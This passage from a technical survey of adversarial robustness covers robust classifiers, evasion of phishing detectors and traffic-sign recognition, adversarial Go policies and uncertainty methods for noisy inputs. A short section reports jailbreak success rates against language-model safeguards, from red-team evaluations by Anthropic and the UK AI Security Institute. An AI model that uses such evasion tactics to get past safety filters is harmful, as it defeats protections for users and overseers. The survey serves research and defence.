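Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri solve this by giving each input the label of the nearest point where data can occur. In this example, inputs below 0.5 are labeled A, those from 0.5 to 5 are labeled B, and those above 5 are labeled A. The point at 1 is then safe against changes of almost 4 in one direction but only 0.5 in the other, so its safe region isn't a ball centered on it. They prove that this classifier is as accurate as possible, and that no equally accurate classifier has larger safe regions around every point.

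A learner doesn't need to be given these regions in advance. A nearest-neighbour classifier takes a vote among the k training examples closest to the input. It approaches the ideal as the number of examples n grows, if k grows faster than log n but more slowly than n. Ordinary accuracy allows k to grow more slowly than log n, but robustness requires more votes because an attacker can search the whole region for a point where the neighbours happen to have misleading labels.

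Testing is harder because the regions depend on the true label probabilities. For photographs, distances between the available images, like those Yang and colleagues measured, only roughly indicate the regions' size. The method also requires a distance measure to be chosen first, so it corrects the radius but not a poor choice of norm.

### Arbitrary and unknown perturbation sets

In *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, Montasser (2023) studies what a learner can achieve for any perturbation set. The results use the VC dimension of a family of classifiers, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Classifiers that label points "yes" inside one interval on a line and "no" outside it have VC dimension 2. They can label two points in all four ways, but with three points, none of them can label the outer two "yes" and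 the middle one "no".

Montasser shows that any family of classifiers with finite VC dimension can be learned robustly, but that the learner sometimes has to return a classifier from outside the family, such as a vote among several members. Adversarial training chooses weights for one fixed architecture, so it always stays inside its family. For some families and perturbation sets, no method that stays inside the family can succeed. The theorem doesn't show that deep networks are such a family, and it doesn't guarantee that the computation is practical, even with enough examples.

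The thesis also covers learners that don't know the perturbation set but can use an attack procedure to find successful perturbations. When test inputs are completely arbitrary, the classifier may decline to answer. One algorithm looks for classifiers that agree with the original classifier on the training data but disagree with it on many test inputs, and rejects the inputs where they disagree.

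Döttling and colleagues prove a limit that applies when the attacker chooses the metric after training. In their simplest example, each input contains the class label encrypted three times, with three different keys. The attacker can replace one of the three parts, and the metric determines which. Each key is so large that the model has room for only one. A learner that knows the metric stores the key to a part that the attacker can't change, and always answers correctly. If the learner doesn't know the metric, the attacker can see which key the model stored and then choose a metric that allows replacing the part that key decrypts. A model with room for all three keys could decrypt every part and take a majority vote.

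In the general version, with n parts, a model must be about n/2 times as large to withstand an unknown metric as a known one. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and an artificial task in which one part of the input reveals nothing about how to read another. The parts of a photograph are much more closely related, so an unknown metric may require a far smaller increase in model size for images. The result is compatible with Montasser's because Montasser's learner can use the attack procedure during training, whereas Döttling and colleagues' attacker acts only after the model is complete.

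## What attackers do outside the laboratory

Spammers, video pirates and thieves each want a particular result from a particular system. Their options depend on what they can alter, what they know and who might notice, not on a norm budget. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that robustness research motivated by security should derive the admissible inputs from these facts.

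### Admissible inputs for real attackers

Like Biggio and Roli, Gilmer and colleagues describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and freedom of action. They also consider whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If attackers commit to a method before the defender trains a model, the defender can collect examples of their attacks and train on them. Most research on defences assumes the defender moves first, so the model has to withstand every attack anyone might design later. Spam filtering lies in between, because both sides keep adapting.

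The table shows five degrees of freedom of action.

| What the attacker may submit | Example | Does the attack start from a given input? |
|---|---|---|
| A change that people can't detect | No compelling example found | Yes |
| Any change that keeps the content | Illegal stream of a boxing match | Yes |
| Anything that looks genuine | Disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards | No |
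| Anything with the required content | Spam, or malware that still works | No |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition | No |

People who stream a boxing match illegally crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters. Viewers can see the changes but gladly put up with them. In the last three rows, the formula for robust risk doesn't apply, because Δ(x) contains changes to a given input x, and a spammer who composes an image from scratch has no x. In those cases, it is more useful to measure the effort needed to find any input that serves the attacker's purpose and gets past the classifier.

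Attackers often benefit from subtle changes, for instance because they delay discovery, but an attacker who can't manage a subtle change can usually make an obvious one instead. Yet well over fifty defence papers surveyed by Gilmer and colleagues used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker gets a random test input and can change it only within a limit set by a norm. These papers only occasionally mention real-world examples, perhaps most often an altered stop sign. Anyone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, without knowing any machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

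### What small budgets can still test

Small budgets remain useful as a minimum test. If an attacker can make every change within 8 levels and others besides, robust accuracy against that attacker can't exceed robust accuracy at 8 levels. Passing the test is much weaker evidence, since Kang and colleagues found that training with a larger L_∞ budget weakened networks against other attacks. The bound also doesn't apply to someone who can only put a sticker on a sign, because they can't control individual pixels and so can't make most of the changes in an L_∞ ball. A network that fails the norm test might still resist stickers.

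Researchers also use small perturbations to study how networks work. Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment used them to find out what networks learn from photographs, and its result doesn't depend on whether any criminal would use such perturbations. Gilmer and colleagues exempt such research from their criticism and object only to treating a score under a norm budget as a measure of security.

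### Phishing pages that evaded a deployed detector

Phishing pages imitate the websites of well-known companies to steal passwords and other private data. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues investigated whether phishers use the methods that researchers study. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI systems, and found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose deployed phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to examine by hand.

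Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, explain how a detector of this kind produces uncertain cases. It measures how closely a page resembles the genuine websites of known brands and accepts any page identical to one of them. It blocks other pages if it has high confidence that they imitate a brand, and accepts them if its confidence is low. Pages in between reach users but are also queued for manual inspection.

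The vast majority of the 9,000 pages were unlike anything in the training data. The team examined a small subset of the rest and released screenshots of 100 evasive pages with *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The phishers used simple tricks, such as changing the style of a company's name or stretching its logo. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that these tricks need few resources and are decades old, and they found no sign of gradient-based attacks.

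This is good evidence that simple changes can get past a commercial detector, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. The queue leaves out every page that the detector confidently accepted, so the sample may be missing the most successful attacks. If the middle range ran from 0.5 to 0.9, for example, the experts would see a page with a confidence of 0.6 but not one that an attacker had pushed down to 0.2. The experts also can't tell from a stretched logo whether its maker guessed once or tested a hundred versions. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, but say they can't yet prove it.

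A phishing page has to evade the detector and also deceive a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed pages that had evaded a company's detector to 126 people without telling them the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived almost everyone, including IT experts, while others were easy to recognise as phishing. Victims don't see the genuine page alongside the fake, so a phisher can make visible changes as long as the fake still looks plausible.

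Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested seven research detectors on real phishing pages, six of them on a set of 451,514 pages. Phishpedia, which compares logos with a reference list, caught 88.0% of the pages that imitated brands it had learned, but only 70.5% when the test included other brands. The team identified 13 kinds of visible change among the detectors' failures. One page, for instance, showed Facebook's name in capitals and a different font. Removing the logo also defeats detectors that depend on it.

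The people who made these phishing pages had little reason to target research models, so a failure doesn't prove that anyone was trying to evade detection. Some failures came from outdated reference lists. Adding newer logos raised Phishpedia's detection rate on learned brands from 74.5% to 88.0%.

### The cost of an attack on a whole system

Attackers face a whole system, and the neural network is only one part of it. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's four-layer spam detector. The early layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system by sending it many inputs. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few inputs reach, and the system delays its final response. An attacker may not learn which input caused which response, so estimating a gradient is hard. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026)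 makes a similar point about network intrusion detection systems, which outsiders normally can't query.

Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, but this leaves out people's time. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured human effort.

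### Patches and posters on road signs

A digital attack changes pixel values directly, whereas a physical attack changes an object that a camera then photographs. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, review 94 physical attacks and explain that lighting, distance and the camera itself all limit their effect. A common remedy is to choose a pattern that works on average over many simulated views:

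maximise the average over views t of loss(f(t(x + δ)), y)

Here t might shrink, rotate or darken the image. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) used random changes of this kind to design altered speed-limit signs. It reports that the signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving conditions, although the designers had no access to the system's internals.

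Later tests on more cars found much weaker effects. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They used published attacks meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign. The cars' software is secret, so they designed the patterns on public models and relied on them transferring to the cars. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, public model and car, 28 had no effect. The average success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers.

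On the public models and at the distances used in the original papers, the team's versions of three attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time. These rates are close to or above the published ones, so flaws in the team's versions can't explain the difference.

A likelier explanation is that commercial systems commonly store a sign's type and position once they have detected it, and keep them until the car has passed the sign. A hiding attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the system could detect the sign. An attack that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once. If an attack succeeds with probability p at each of n independent moments, then

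success of hiding = pⁿ

success of a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that must hide a sign at all 20 moments, and has a 90% chance at each, succeeds overall in only 12% of cases. A false sign needs to work only once, so even a 10% chance at each moment gives it an overall success rate of 88%. These figures treat the moments as independent, but neighbouring video frames are similar, so the real gap may be smaller. By Wang and colleagues' measures, the success rates of some hiding attacks dropped from a published 50 to 90% or so to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

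Storing signs makes the car harder to fool but doesn't make the network more robust. It also leaves some cars exposed. A low average over cars doesn't show that any one of them is safe, and the 6.67% average implies that the two effective combinations worked every time. For one of these combinations, the original paper had reported a transfer rate below 20%.

### Legal but unusual positions in Go

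The rules of the board game Go define exactly what an opponent may do, and every legal game is admissible, however strange. The rules also determine who has won, so nobody has to judge whether a change has altered the correct label.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo, an open-source program that plays better than the strongest human players. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It plays ordinary Go badly, but it steers the game towards positions that rarely occur in normal games. In these positions, KataGo surrounds some stones with a ring of its own and doesn't recognise in time that the opponent can capture the ring. Human experts learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

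Attempts to repair Go programs have had limited success. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs, each against an opponent newly trained to beat the repaired program, as adaptive evaluation requires.

| Repair | Win rate of a newly trained opponent |
|---|---|
| Training on positions constructed by hand | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
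| A different architecture, the vision transformer | 78% |

Some repairs protected against the older attacks, but the new opponents mostly found other versions of the same weakness with rings of stones, so the programs had learned particular examples and not the general rule. These opponents could practise against a copy of the program as often as necessary, which an attacker on a closed system usually can't do.

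### Text without a distance limit

Users can send a language model almost any text, not just text within a set distance of a given sentence, so developers measure how often a set of attempts succeeds or how long experts need to find one that does. Anthropic reported in 2025 that 86% of 10,000 automatically generated attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded without its added filters, and 4.4% succeeded with them. The UK's AI Security Institute reported later that year that it had got past the safeguards of every system it tested. For one kind of misuse, though, the time its experts needed rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart.

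A success rate measured with a fixed set of attempts is only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve. Nasr and colleagues showed, by adapting attacks to published defences, that the true rate can be far higher. The time an attack takes experts is closer to what Gilmer and colleagues' argument implies we should measure, but it depends on which experts take part. Both reports predate the models of 2026.

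### Missing cases in field records

Companies have little reason to publish successful attacks on their products, and a victim may never find out that someone manipulated an input. Draganovic and colleagues had to sign a confidentiality agreement to obtain the pages they studied. An absence of incidents in a public database is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

Published cases can also exaggerate the threat. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposed real-world attacks, most of them from ATLAS, a public catalogue maintained by the research organisation MITRE. In some cases, academics had attacked a real product without malice, and it was unclear whether anyone else would want to. In others, the attack wouldn't have achieved a real attacker's goal. Likewise, researchers carried out the road-sign tests, and nobody knows how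 often criminals have tried anything similar.

Selection affects even very large collections. Ji and colleagues started with 15.7 million reported phishing addresses, but their crawler could open only 6.1 million, mainly because of server shutdowns and network errors. They then kept only designs that appeared in more than 20 screenshots. The collection therefore misses short-lived pages and rare designs, where a new method of evasion might first appear.

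Failed attempts are the hardest to count. The 9,000 uncertain pages would be 9% of the phishing pages the detector received that month if it received 100,000, but only 0.09% if it received 10 million. Without this total, we can tell how much work the company's experts had, but not how robust the detector was.

Field evidence also reflects what attackers do under current conditions. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the easiest method that works, which at present may be stretching a logo. If detectors learn to handle stretched logos, attackers may find it worthwhile to use harder methods, including those that use gradients.

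## Statistical models of uncertain inputs

The definition of robust risk assumes a known input x, but a cheap sensor or a worn scanner gives only a noisy reading of x. Statisticians studied noisy inputs long before deep learning, mostly in regression, where the output is a number instead of a class.

### Four sources of uncertainty

Suppose a network predicts the ozone level in a city from the temperature. Its prediction can be wrong for four different reasons.

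| Uncertainty about | Example | Does more training data of the same kind remove it? | Methods that represent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input | The thermometer has random errors | No | Errors in variables |
| The label | Ozone also depends on the wind | No | A predicted variance for the label |
| The model | The training data include few hot days | Yes | Bayesian neural networks |
| The future distribution | Next summer is hotter, or the thermometer is new | No | Distributionally robust optimisation |

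Researchers often divide uncertainty into only two categories, aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge of the right model. Martin and Elster (2021), in *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning*, object that regression networks usually attribute all the randomness in the data to the label. When a network predicts ozone from temperature, for example, noise in the ozone labels doesn't matter to someone who wants the true value of the regression curve at the true temperature, but an error in the thermometer does.

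### Errors in variables

The simplest model of a noisy input has a straight line in it:

reading x = ζ + input noise

label y = βζ + label noise

Here ζ is the unobserved true input and β is the true slope. *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data* (2026) calls this the classical measurement error model when the noise is normal with mean zero, and notes that the noise variance is known for some medical devices.

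Let ζ have a variance of 1 and the input noise a variance of 0.25. A least-squares fit of y on x gives the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x:

fitted slope = β × 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8β

The noise adds to the variance of the readings but not to their covariance with the label, so the fitted line becomes flatter, an effect statisticians call attenuation. More data makes the estimate more precise, but it still converges to 0.8β instead of β.

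Whether this is a mistake depends on how the slope is used. If the true inputs follow a normal distribution around zero, the best guess of ζ after a reading of x is 0.8x, because an extreme reading is probably extreme partly because of noise. A slope of 0.8β is therefore right for predicting y from further readings by the same sensor. The table shows the mean squared error for β = 1 and no label noise.

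| Slope used | Old sensor, noise variance 0.25 | Better sensor, noise variance 0.05 | Perfect sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.072 | 0.040 |
| 0.952 | 0.229 | 0.048 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0 |

With the old sensor, the true slope gives worse predictions than the attenuated one. With the better sensor, the attenuated line is 50% worse than the best line for the new readings, even though only the sensor has changed. A change in the population has a similar effect. If the variance of the true inputs rises to 4 and the sensor stays the same, the best slope becomes 0.94.

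The usual prediction interval from linear regression remains correct for noisy inputs, provided that the distributions of the inputs and of the measurement errors stay the same. *Conformal Prediction for Astronomy Data with Measurement Error* (Giertych, Williams and Ghosh, 2024) credits this general rule to a 1947 paper by Lindley. In the example, the 95% interval is the prediction plus or minus 0.88. If the sensor deteriorates until its noise variance is 1, that interval contains the true value only about 71% of the time.

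### Networks with noisy inputs

Replacing the line βζ with a network f(ζ) leaves the model otherwise unchanged. Wright (1999), in *Bayesian Approach to Neural-Network Modeling with Input Uncertainty*, treated the true inputs as hidden variables. For small, symmetric noise, the usual error bar gains a term that depends on the noise variance. For larger noise, Wright sampled the true inputs and the network's weights together to infer the curve over the noiseless inputs. The method requires a model of the noise and one hidden input for each training example. For CIFAR-10, those hidden inputs would contain about 154 million values.

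Martin and Elster's method avoids storing these values. At each training step, it draws several possible true inputs for every reading, runs them all through the network, and averages the resulting probabilities of the label before taking the logarithm. If the true inputs have a normal prior distribution with mean 0 and variance λ², and the noise variance is σ², the draws come from a normal distribution with

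mean = x / (1 + σ²/λ²) and variance = σ² / (1 + σ²/λ²)

With λ² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the mean is 0.8x and the variance is 0.2, as in the straight-line example.

In their experiments, Martin and Elster used a flat prior instead, which centres the draws on the reading. They found that training then often drove the estimated input noise to zero, because label noise could account for all the scatter. To prevent this, they fixed the ratio between the standard deviations of the input noise and the label noise, as in Deming regression.

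Switching off random hidden units approximates the uncertainty in the weights, because each pattern of active units acts as a different network. The variance of a prediction has two parts. The epistemic part is the variance across networks for a given true input, averaged over the possible true inputs. The aleatoric part is the variance of the networks' average prediction across the possible true inputs.

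Checking the resulting intervals required data with a known true curve. One test used a hat-shaped curve with one input and 300 training examples, and the other used a more complicated function with five inputs and 100,000 examples. The label noise had a standard deviation of 0.30. Coverage in the table is the share of true values within 1.96 standard deviations of the prediction, so it should be 95%. The prediction error is the root-mean-square error on noisy test data.

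| Function | Input noise (standard deviation) | Coverage, ordinary network | Coverage, errors in variables | Prediction error, ordinary | Prediction error, errors in variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input | 0.05 | 90% | 97% | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| One input | 0.10 | 72% | 91% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Five inputs | 0.05 | 80% | 96% | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Five inputs | 0.10 | 42% | 79% | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The new method barely changes the predictions, and makes them slightly worse with five inputs, but its intervals reflect the uncertainty far more accurately. Training took about twice as long with five draws per reading.

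Part of this gain comes from information that a user might not have. Martin and Elster set the noise ratio slightly below the true one, which they knew because they had added the noise themselves. They also tried the method on measurements of 1,599 wines and on house prices in Boston, but nobody knows the noise-free values for those datasets, so they couldn't compute coverage.

The flat prior suits true inputs that are spread evenly over a range much wider than the noise, as in the test with one input. But under this prior the best guess of the true input is the reading itself, so in the straight-line example the fitted slope would stay at 0.8β if training also estimated the overall noise level.

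### Training with added noise

Developers sometimes add random noise to clean training inputs on purpose. Bishop (1995) showed in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* that small noise acts approximately as a penalty on steep functions. Let the noise η have mean zero and variance s² in each of the d input values, independently, and let g be the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input. A second-order expansion gives

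f(x + η) ≈ f(x) + g·η + ½ ηᵀHη

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Put this into the squared loss and average over the noise, keeping terms up to s²:

E[ (y − f(x + η))² ] ≈ (y − f(x))² + s²|g|² − s²(y − f(x)) × (sum of the diagonal of H)

If the network is flexible enough to come close to the average label at each input, the errors y − f(x) average out and the last term nearly vanishes. This leaves the ordinary loss plus s² times the squared length of the gradient.

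For a straight line with slope w, the second derivative is zero and the result is exact. With inputs of variance 1 and added noise of variance 0.25, training minimises (β − w)² + 0.25w², apart from a constant, where β is the true slope. The minimum is at w = 0.8β. Noise added by a developer therefore flattens the line exactly as much as sensor noise of the same variance, so training with added noise can't correct for sensor noise. If the readings already contain noise of variance 0.25, adding the same amount again lowers the slope from 0.8β to 0.67β. Adding noise to clean training data makes sense when the future inputs will be noisy.

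The approximation fails when the noise is large enough to move the input into regions where the function's curvature is different. It is particularly unreliable for ReLU networks, because their second derivative is zero almost everywhere and they bend only at kinks, which the expansion does not capture.

Another common precaution is a robust loss, which limits the influence of large errors. The Huber loss grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. Lederer (2020), in *Risk Bounds for Robust Deep Learning*, proves that networks trained with such losses come close to the best network of their kind, with a gap that shrinks as 1/√n for n training examples. The proof requires only that the inputs and the label noise have finite variances, so it allows inputs with occasional huge errors. But the theorem bounds the loss on inputs as the model receives them, so in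 the straight-line example, a model that has learned the attenuated slope satisfies the bound and still predicts badly from a more accurate sensor's readings.

### How input noise passes through a trained network

After training, a user may want to know how uncertain the output is for one noisy reading. The quickest estimate treats the network as linear near the reading:

output variance ≈ gᵀΣg

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the input noise. For independent noise of variance s², this equals s²|g|², the same quantity as Bishop's penalty. Noise training therefore lowers the output variance that input noise causes.

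The estimate requires only one gradient, but it can be badly wrong where the function is nonlinear. For example, the toy network from the discussion of certificates has a margin of 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1.5 − |x|. Suppose the true input follows a normal distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Software usually takes the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0, so the first-order formula gives an output variance of zero, while the true variance is 0.091.

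Layer-wise methods instead compute the mean and variance of each unit's output and pass these to the next layer. For a single ReLU whose input x is normal with mean 0 and variance 0.25, the calculation is exact and gives an output variance of 0.085. If the next layer computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a method that treats the two outputs as independent adds their variances and gives 0.170. This is almost twice the true value, because one output is zero whenever the other is positive. If the next layer instead computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, the method still gives 0.170, but the true variance is 0.25. Tracking the covariances solves this problem but requires a matrix with as many rows and columns as the layer has units.

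Even with the correct mean and variance, a normal approximation may give a poor estimate of the probability of a negative margin. The margin has a mean of 1.10 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so the approximation gives a probability of about 0.013%. The margin is actually negative when |x| exceeds 1.5, which has a probability of 0.27%, about twenty times as high.

Sampling avoids all these approximations by drawing possible true inputs, running each through the network and examining the outputs. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws, and rare failures require very many draws. The draws must also come from the distribution of the true input given the reading. In the straight-line example, after a reading of 2, this distribution has a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 0.2. A common mistake is to add sensor noise to the reading, which gives draws with a mean of 2 and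 a variance of 0.25.

### Distributions, sets and balls of distributions

A probability distribution is only one way to describe uncertainty about the input. A bounded set specifies which inputs are possible but not how likely each one is. A ball of distributions contains every distribution within some distance of the observed one, and suits someone who has a rough model of the data but doesn't trust it fully. Each description leads to a different training method.

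| Description | Training method | What someone must specify | Cost of a training step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability distribution | Noise training | The noise distribution | About the same as ordinary training | Little protection against the worst case |
| Bounded set | Adversarial training | Every change that counts | About 11 times as much with a ten-step attack | Treats unlikely changes like likely ones |
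| Ball of distributions | Distributionally robust optimisation | A distance and a radius | Similar to adversarial training | Guarantees only for small balls and smooth networks |

A bounded set fits rounding errors well, since a temperature given to the nearest degree is off by at most half a degree. It fits normally distributed noise poorly in high dimensions. For a single value, a range of two standard deviations either way contains the true value about 95% of the time. To contain all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image with the same probability, the range must extend 4.3 standard deviations either way, and most of the resulting box consists of combinations that the noise almost never produces.

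The penalties differ greatly as well. Under the linear approximation, an L_2 attack of length ε raises a squared loss with error r by

2ε|r||g| + ε²|g|²

Random noise with a typical length of ε has a variance of ε²/d in each value and adds only ε²|g|²/d. For CIFAR-10, the attack's second term alone is 3,072 times as large. Training with noise therefore does little against attackers, unless a method such as randomised smoothing also adds noise at prediction time and takes a vote among the resulting predictions.

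Distributionally robust optimisation minimises

max over distributions Q within distance ρ of the data, of E_Q[ loss ]

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, measured the distance by the cost of moving the data, where moving one input costs the square of the distance moved. They replaced the limit ρ with a price γ, so that the attack on each training input x looks for the x′ that maximises

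loss(f(x′), y) − γ|x′ − x|²

The limit now applies to the data as a whole instead of to each input. For example, suppose the loss rises by 1 per unit of distance on one photograph and by 3 on another. An attacker who can move each photograph by up to 0.5 can raise the average loss by 1.0. If the limit is instead an average squared distance of 0.25, the attacker can move the first photograph by 0.22 and the second by 0.67, which raises the average loss by 1.12.

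If the penalty γ is larger than the curvature of the loss, the expression has a single peak and a gradient search finds it. The method then yields a proven bound on the worst average loss, which ordinary adversarial training does not. But a large γ allows only small perturbations, and the proof requires smooth activation functions, which rules out ReLU. With a smaller γ, the search may miss the maximum, and the bound no longer holds.

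All three methods start from the inputs in the training set. If those inputs are noisy readings, the methods make the network less sensitive to changes in the readings, but none of them recovers the relation between the true input and the label, because that requires a model of how the readings arose.

### Bayesian networks and attacks

Training a Bayesian neural network turns a prior probability distribution over its weights into a posterior, and its prediction is the average output of many networks drawn from this posterior. Hartmann and Richter see such networks as a more robust form of deep learning. They cite several studies in which Bayesian networks resisted attacks better or helped to detect them, and evidence that predictions became less certain as attacks grew stronger. They also cite a theorem from *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Wicker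 and colleagues, 2020) that the average prediction is robust to gradient-based attacks in the limit of very large networks and unlimited data.

Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary helps explain how averaging can work. In that example, every training image has the value 0 on a second axis, so the data can't determine that axis's weight. Suppose the posterior gives equal probability to two networks, one computing (first value + 20 × second value) and the other (first value − 20 × second value). A perturbation of length 0.05 can change either network's classification, but the second axis cancels in their average, which raises the required length to 1.

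The cancellation requires the exact posterior. If the posterior probabilities are 60% and 40% instead of equal, the average still puts a weight of 4 on the second axis, and a perturbation of length 0.24 is enough. A practical network also averages a limited number of draws. With ten draws from the equal posterior, the remaining weight is typically about 6 and the required length about 0.16.

Hartmann and Richter acknowledge that accurate posteriors are out of reach for large networks. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that becomes exact in the long run, is too slow, and faster methods don't guarantee a good approximation, so any failure could be blamed on the approximation. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Attacking Bayes*. Even fairly simple attacks defeated Bayesian networks, including ones sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, as well as systems that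 used the network's uncertainty to detect adversarial examples. They traced earlier claims of robustness partly to experimental errors, much as Athalye and colleagues had done for other defences.

These attacks do not contradict the theorem, because no real network satisfies its conditions. But they show that being Bayesian is not enough to make a network robust in practice. A rise in uncertainty under an ordinary attack is also weak evidence of robustness, since an adaptive attack can aim to keep the uncertainty low.

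Bayesian networks are no better suited to noisy sensors, because uncertainty about the weights differs from uncertainty about the input. In the straight-line example with β = 1 and no label noise, an ordinary Bayesian fit to 10,000 noisy readings gives a slope of 0.800 with a standard deviation of about 0.004. This is 50 standard deviations below the correct slope for the true inputs. Even if the true slope were known exactly, leaving no uncertainty about the weights, the true input would still have a standard deviation of 0.45 after a reading from the old sensor, and so would the correct output. A posterior over weights can't represent this remaining uncertainty, however accurately it is computed. Martin and Elster's model can, because it includes the true input as a separate unknown.

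### Conformal prediction with noisy inputs

Conformal prediction gives intervals with guaranteed coverage without modelling the noise. The simplest version runs a trained network on, say, 99 new examples with known labels and records the size of each error. The 90th smallest error becomes the half-width of all future intervals. If the next example comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so the interval contains the label at least 90% of the time. The proof requires only exchangeability, meaning that the order of the examples carries no information.

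This guarantee still holds for noisy inputs as long as the 99 examples and the future ones are equally noisy. Lindley'sModel required the same condition, but here it applies to any network and any noise distribution. The guarantee only covers the average over all inputs, so intervals can be too short for the noisiest readings and too long for the cleanest.

Giertych and colleagues address this for planets outside the solar system, whose masses astronomers predict from their radii. The size of the measurement error varies from planet to planet, and astronomers know only upper and lower bounds on its variance. The method divides each squared error by

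η = variance of the natural scatter + variance of the mass error + slope² × variance of the radius error

The last term is the first-order formula for how noise in a function's input affects its output. For example, if the first two terms add up to 0.10 and the slope is 2, the scale √η is 0.37 for a planet whose radius error has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.68 for one with a standard deviation of 0.3. A prediction error of 0.7 is therefore unusual for the first planet and ordinary for the second. In simulations, the intervals reached their intended coverage under various error distributions. The guarantee is only approximate, because it depends on the linear approximation and on estimated variances.

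Noise in the calibration labels can make prediction intervals much too wide, as *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) reports. For example, if the network's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the label noise has one of 0.4, the errors on the calibration data have a standard deviation of 0.5. An interval meant to contain 90% of the true labels then contains more than 99%. Too much coverage is safer than too little, but label noise doesn't always cause it. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) proves that for any label noise, some way of scoring errors makes coverage worse, so a general guarantee has to account for the size of the noise.

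The hardest case is when the data change between calibration and use. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (Choi, 2026) studies this in air monitoring, where cheap sensors predict what an expensive reference instrument would measure. During use, only the cheap sensors' readings are available. The method assumes that the sensors still respond in the same way to a given concentration and type of weather. It then estimates the change in concentrations that best explains the new readings and adjusts the prediction intervals to match.

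Choi tested this on 7,344 hourly measurements of carbon monoxide, aiming for 90% coverage. The last column shows a reference method that uses labels from the new period, which the other methods don't have.

| Change | No adjustment | Adjusted for the new inputs | Adjusted, assuming stable sensors | Calibrated with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays to weekends | 86.7% | 88.7% | 89.4% | 89.2% |
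| Spring to autumn | 75.1% | 73.3% | 70.8% | 89.9% |
| One year to the next | 43.7% | 45.1% | 49.1% | 88.6% |

When Choi selected data so that the sensors' response stayed the same, the adjustment raised coverage from 86.1% to 90.1%. Over real seasons it made coverage worse, and over a year half of the intervals missed the true value. According to the data set's documentation, the sensors drifted, but Choi can't tell whether drift, coarse weather categories or a poor model caused the failures.

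The adjustment can also leave coverage too low when the assumption is right. In one calculation, the standard deviation of a sensor's signal is a quarter that of its noise, and 2,000 new readings give 83.9% coverage even with unlimited calibration data. Most of the loss comes from estimating how much the outcomes vary. If only their average has to be estimated, coverage is 89.9%.

### What readings alone cannot identify

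Two explanations can fit the same data equally well. Suppose a sensor's readings have a variance of 1.25, the labels have a variance of 1.5, and their covariance is 1. In one explanation, the sensor is perfect, the slope relating the true input to the label is 0.8, and the label noise has a variance of 0.7. In the other, the sensor noise has a variance of 0.25, the slope is 1, and the label noise has a variance of 0.5. If everything is normally distributed, both explanations predict the same distribution of readings and labels, so no amount of such data or computing can distinguish them. They do predict different results for a more accurate sensor. Data that aren't normal can contain more information, but using it requires relying on an assumed shape for the curve or the noise.

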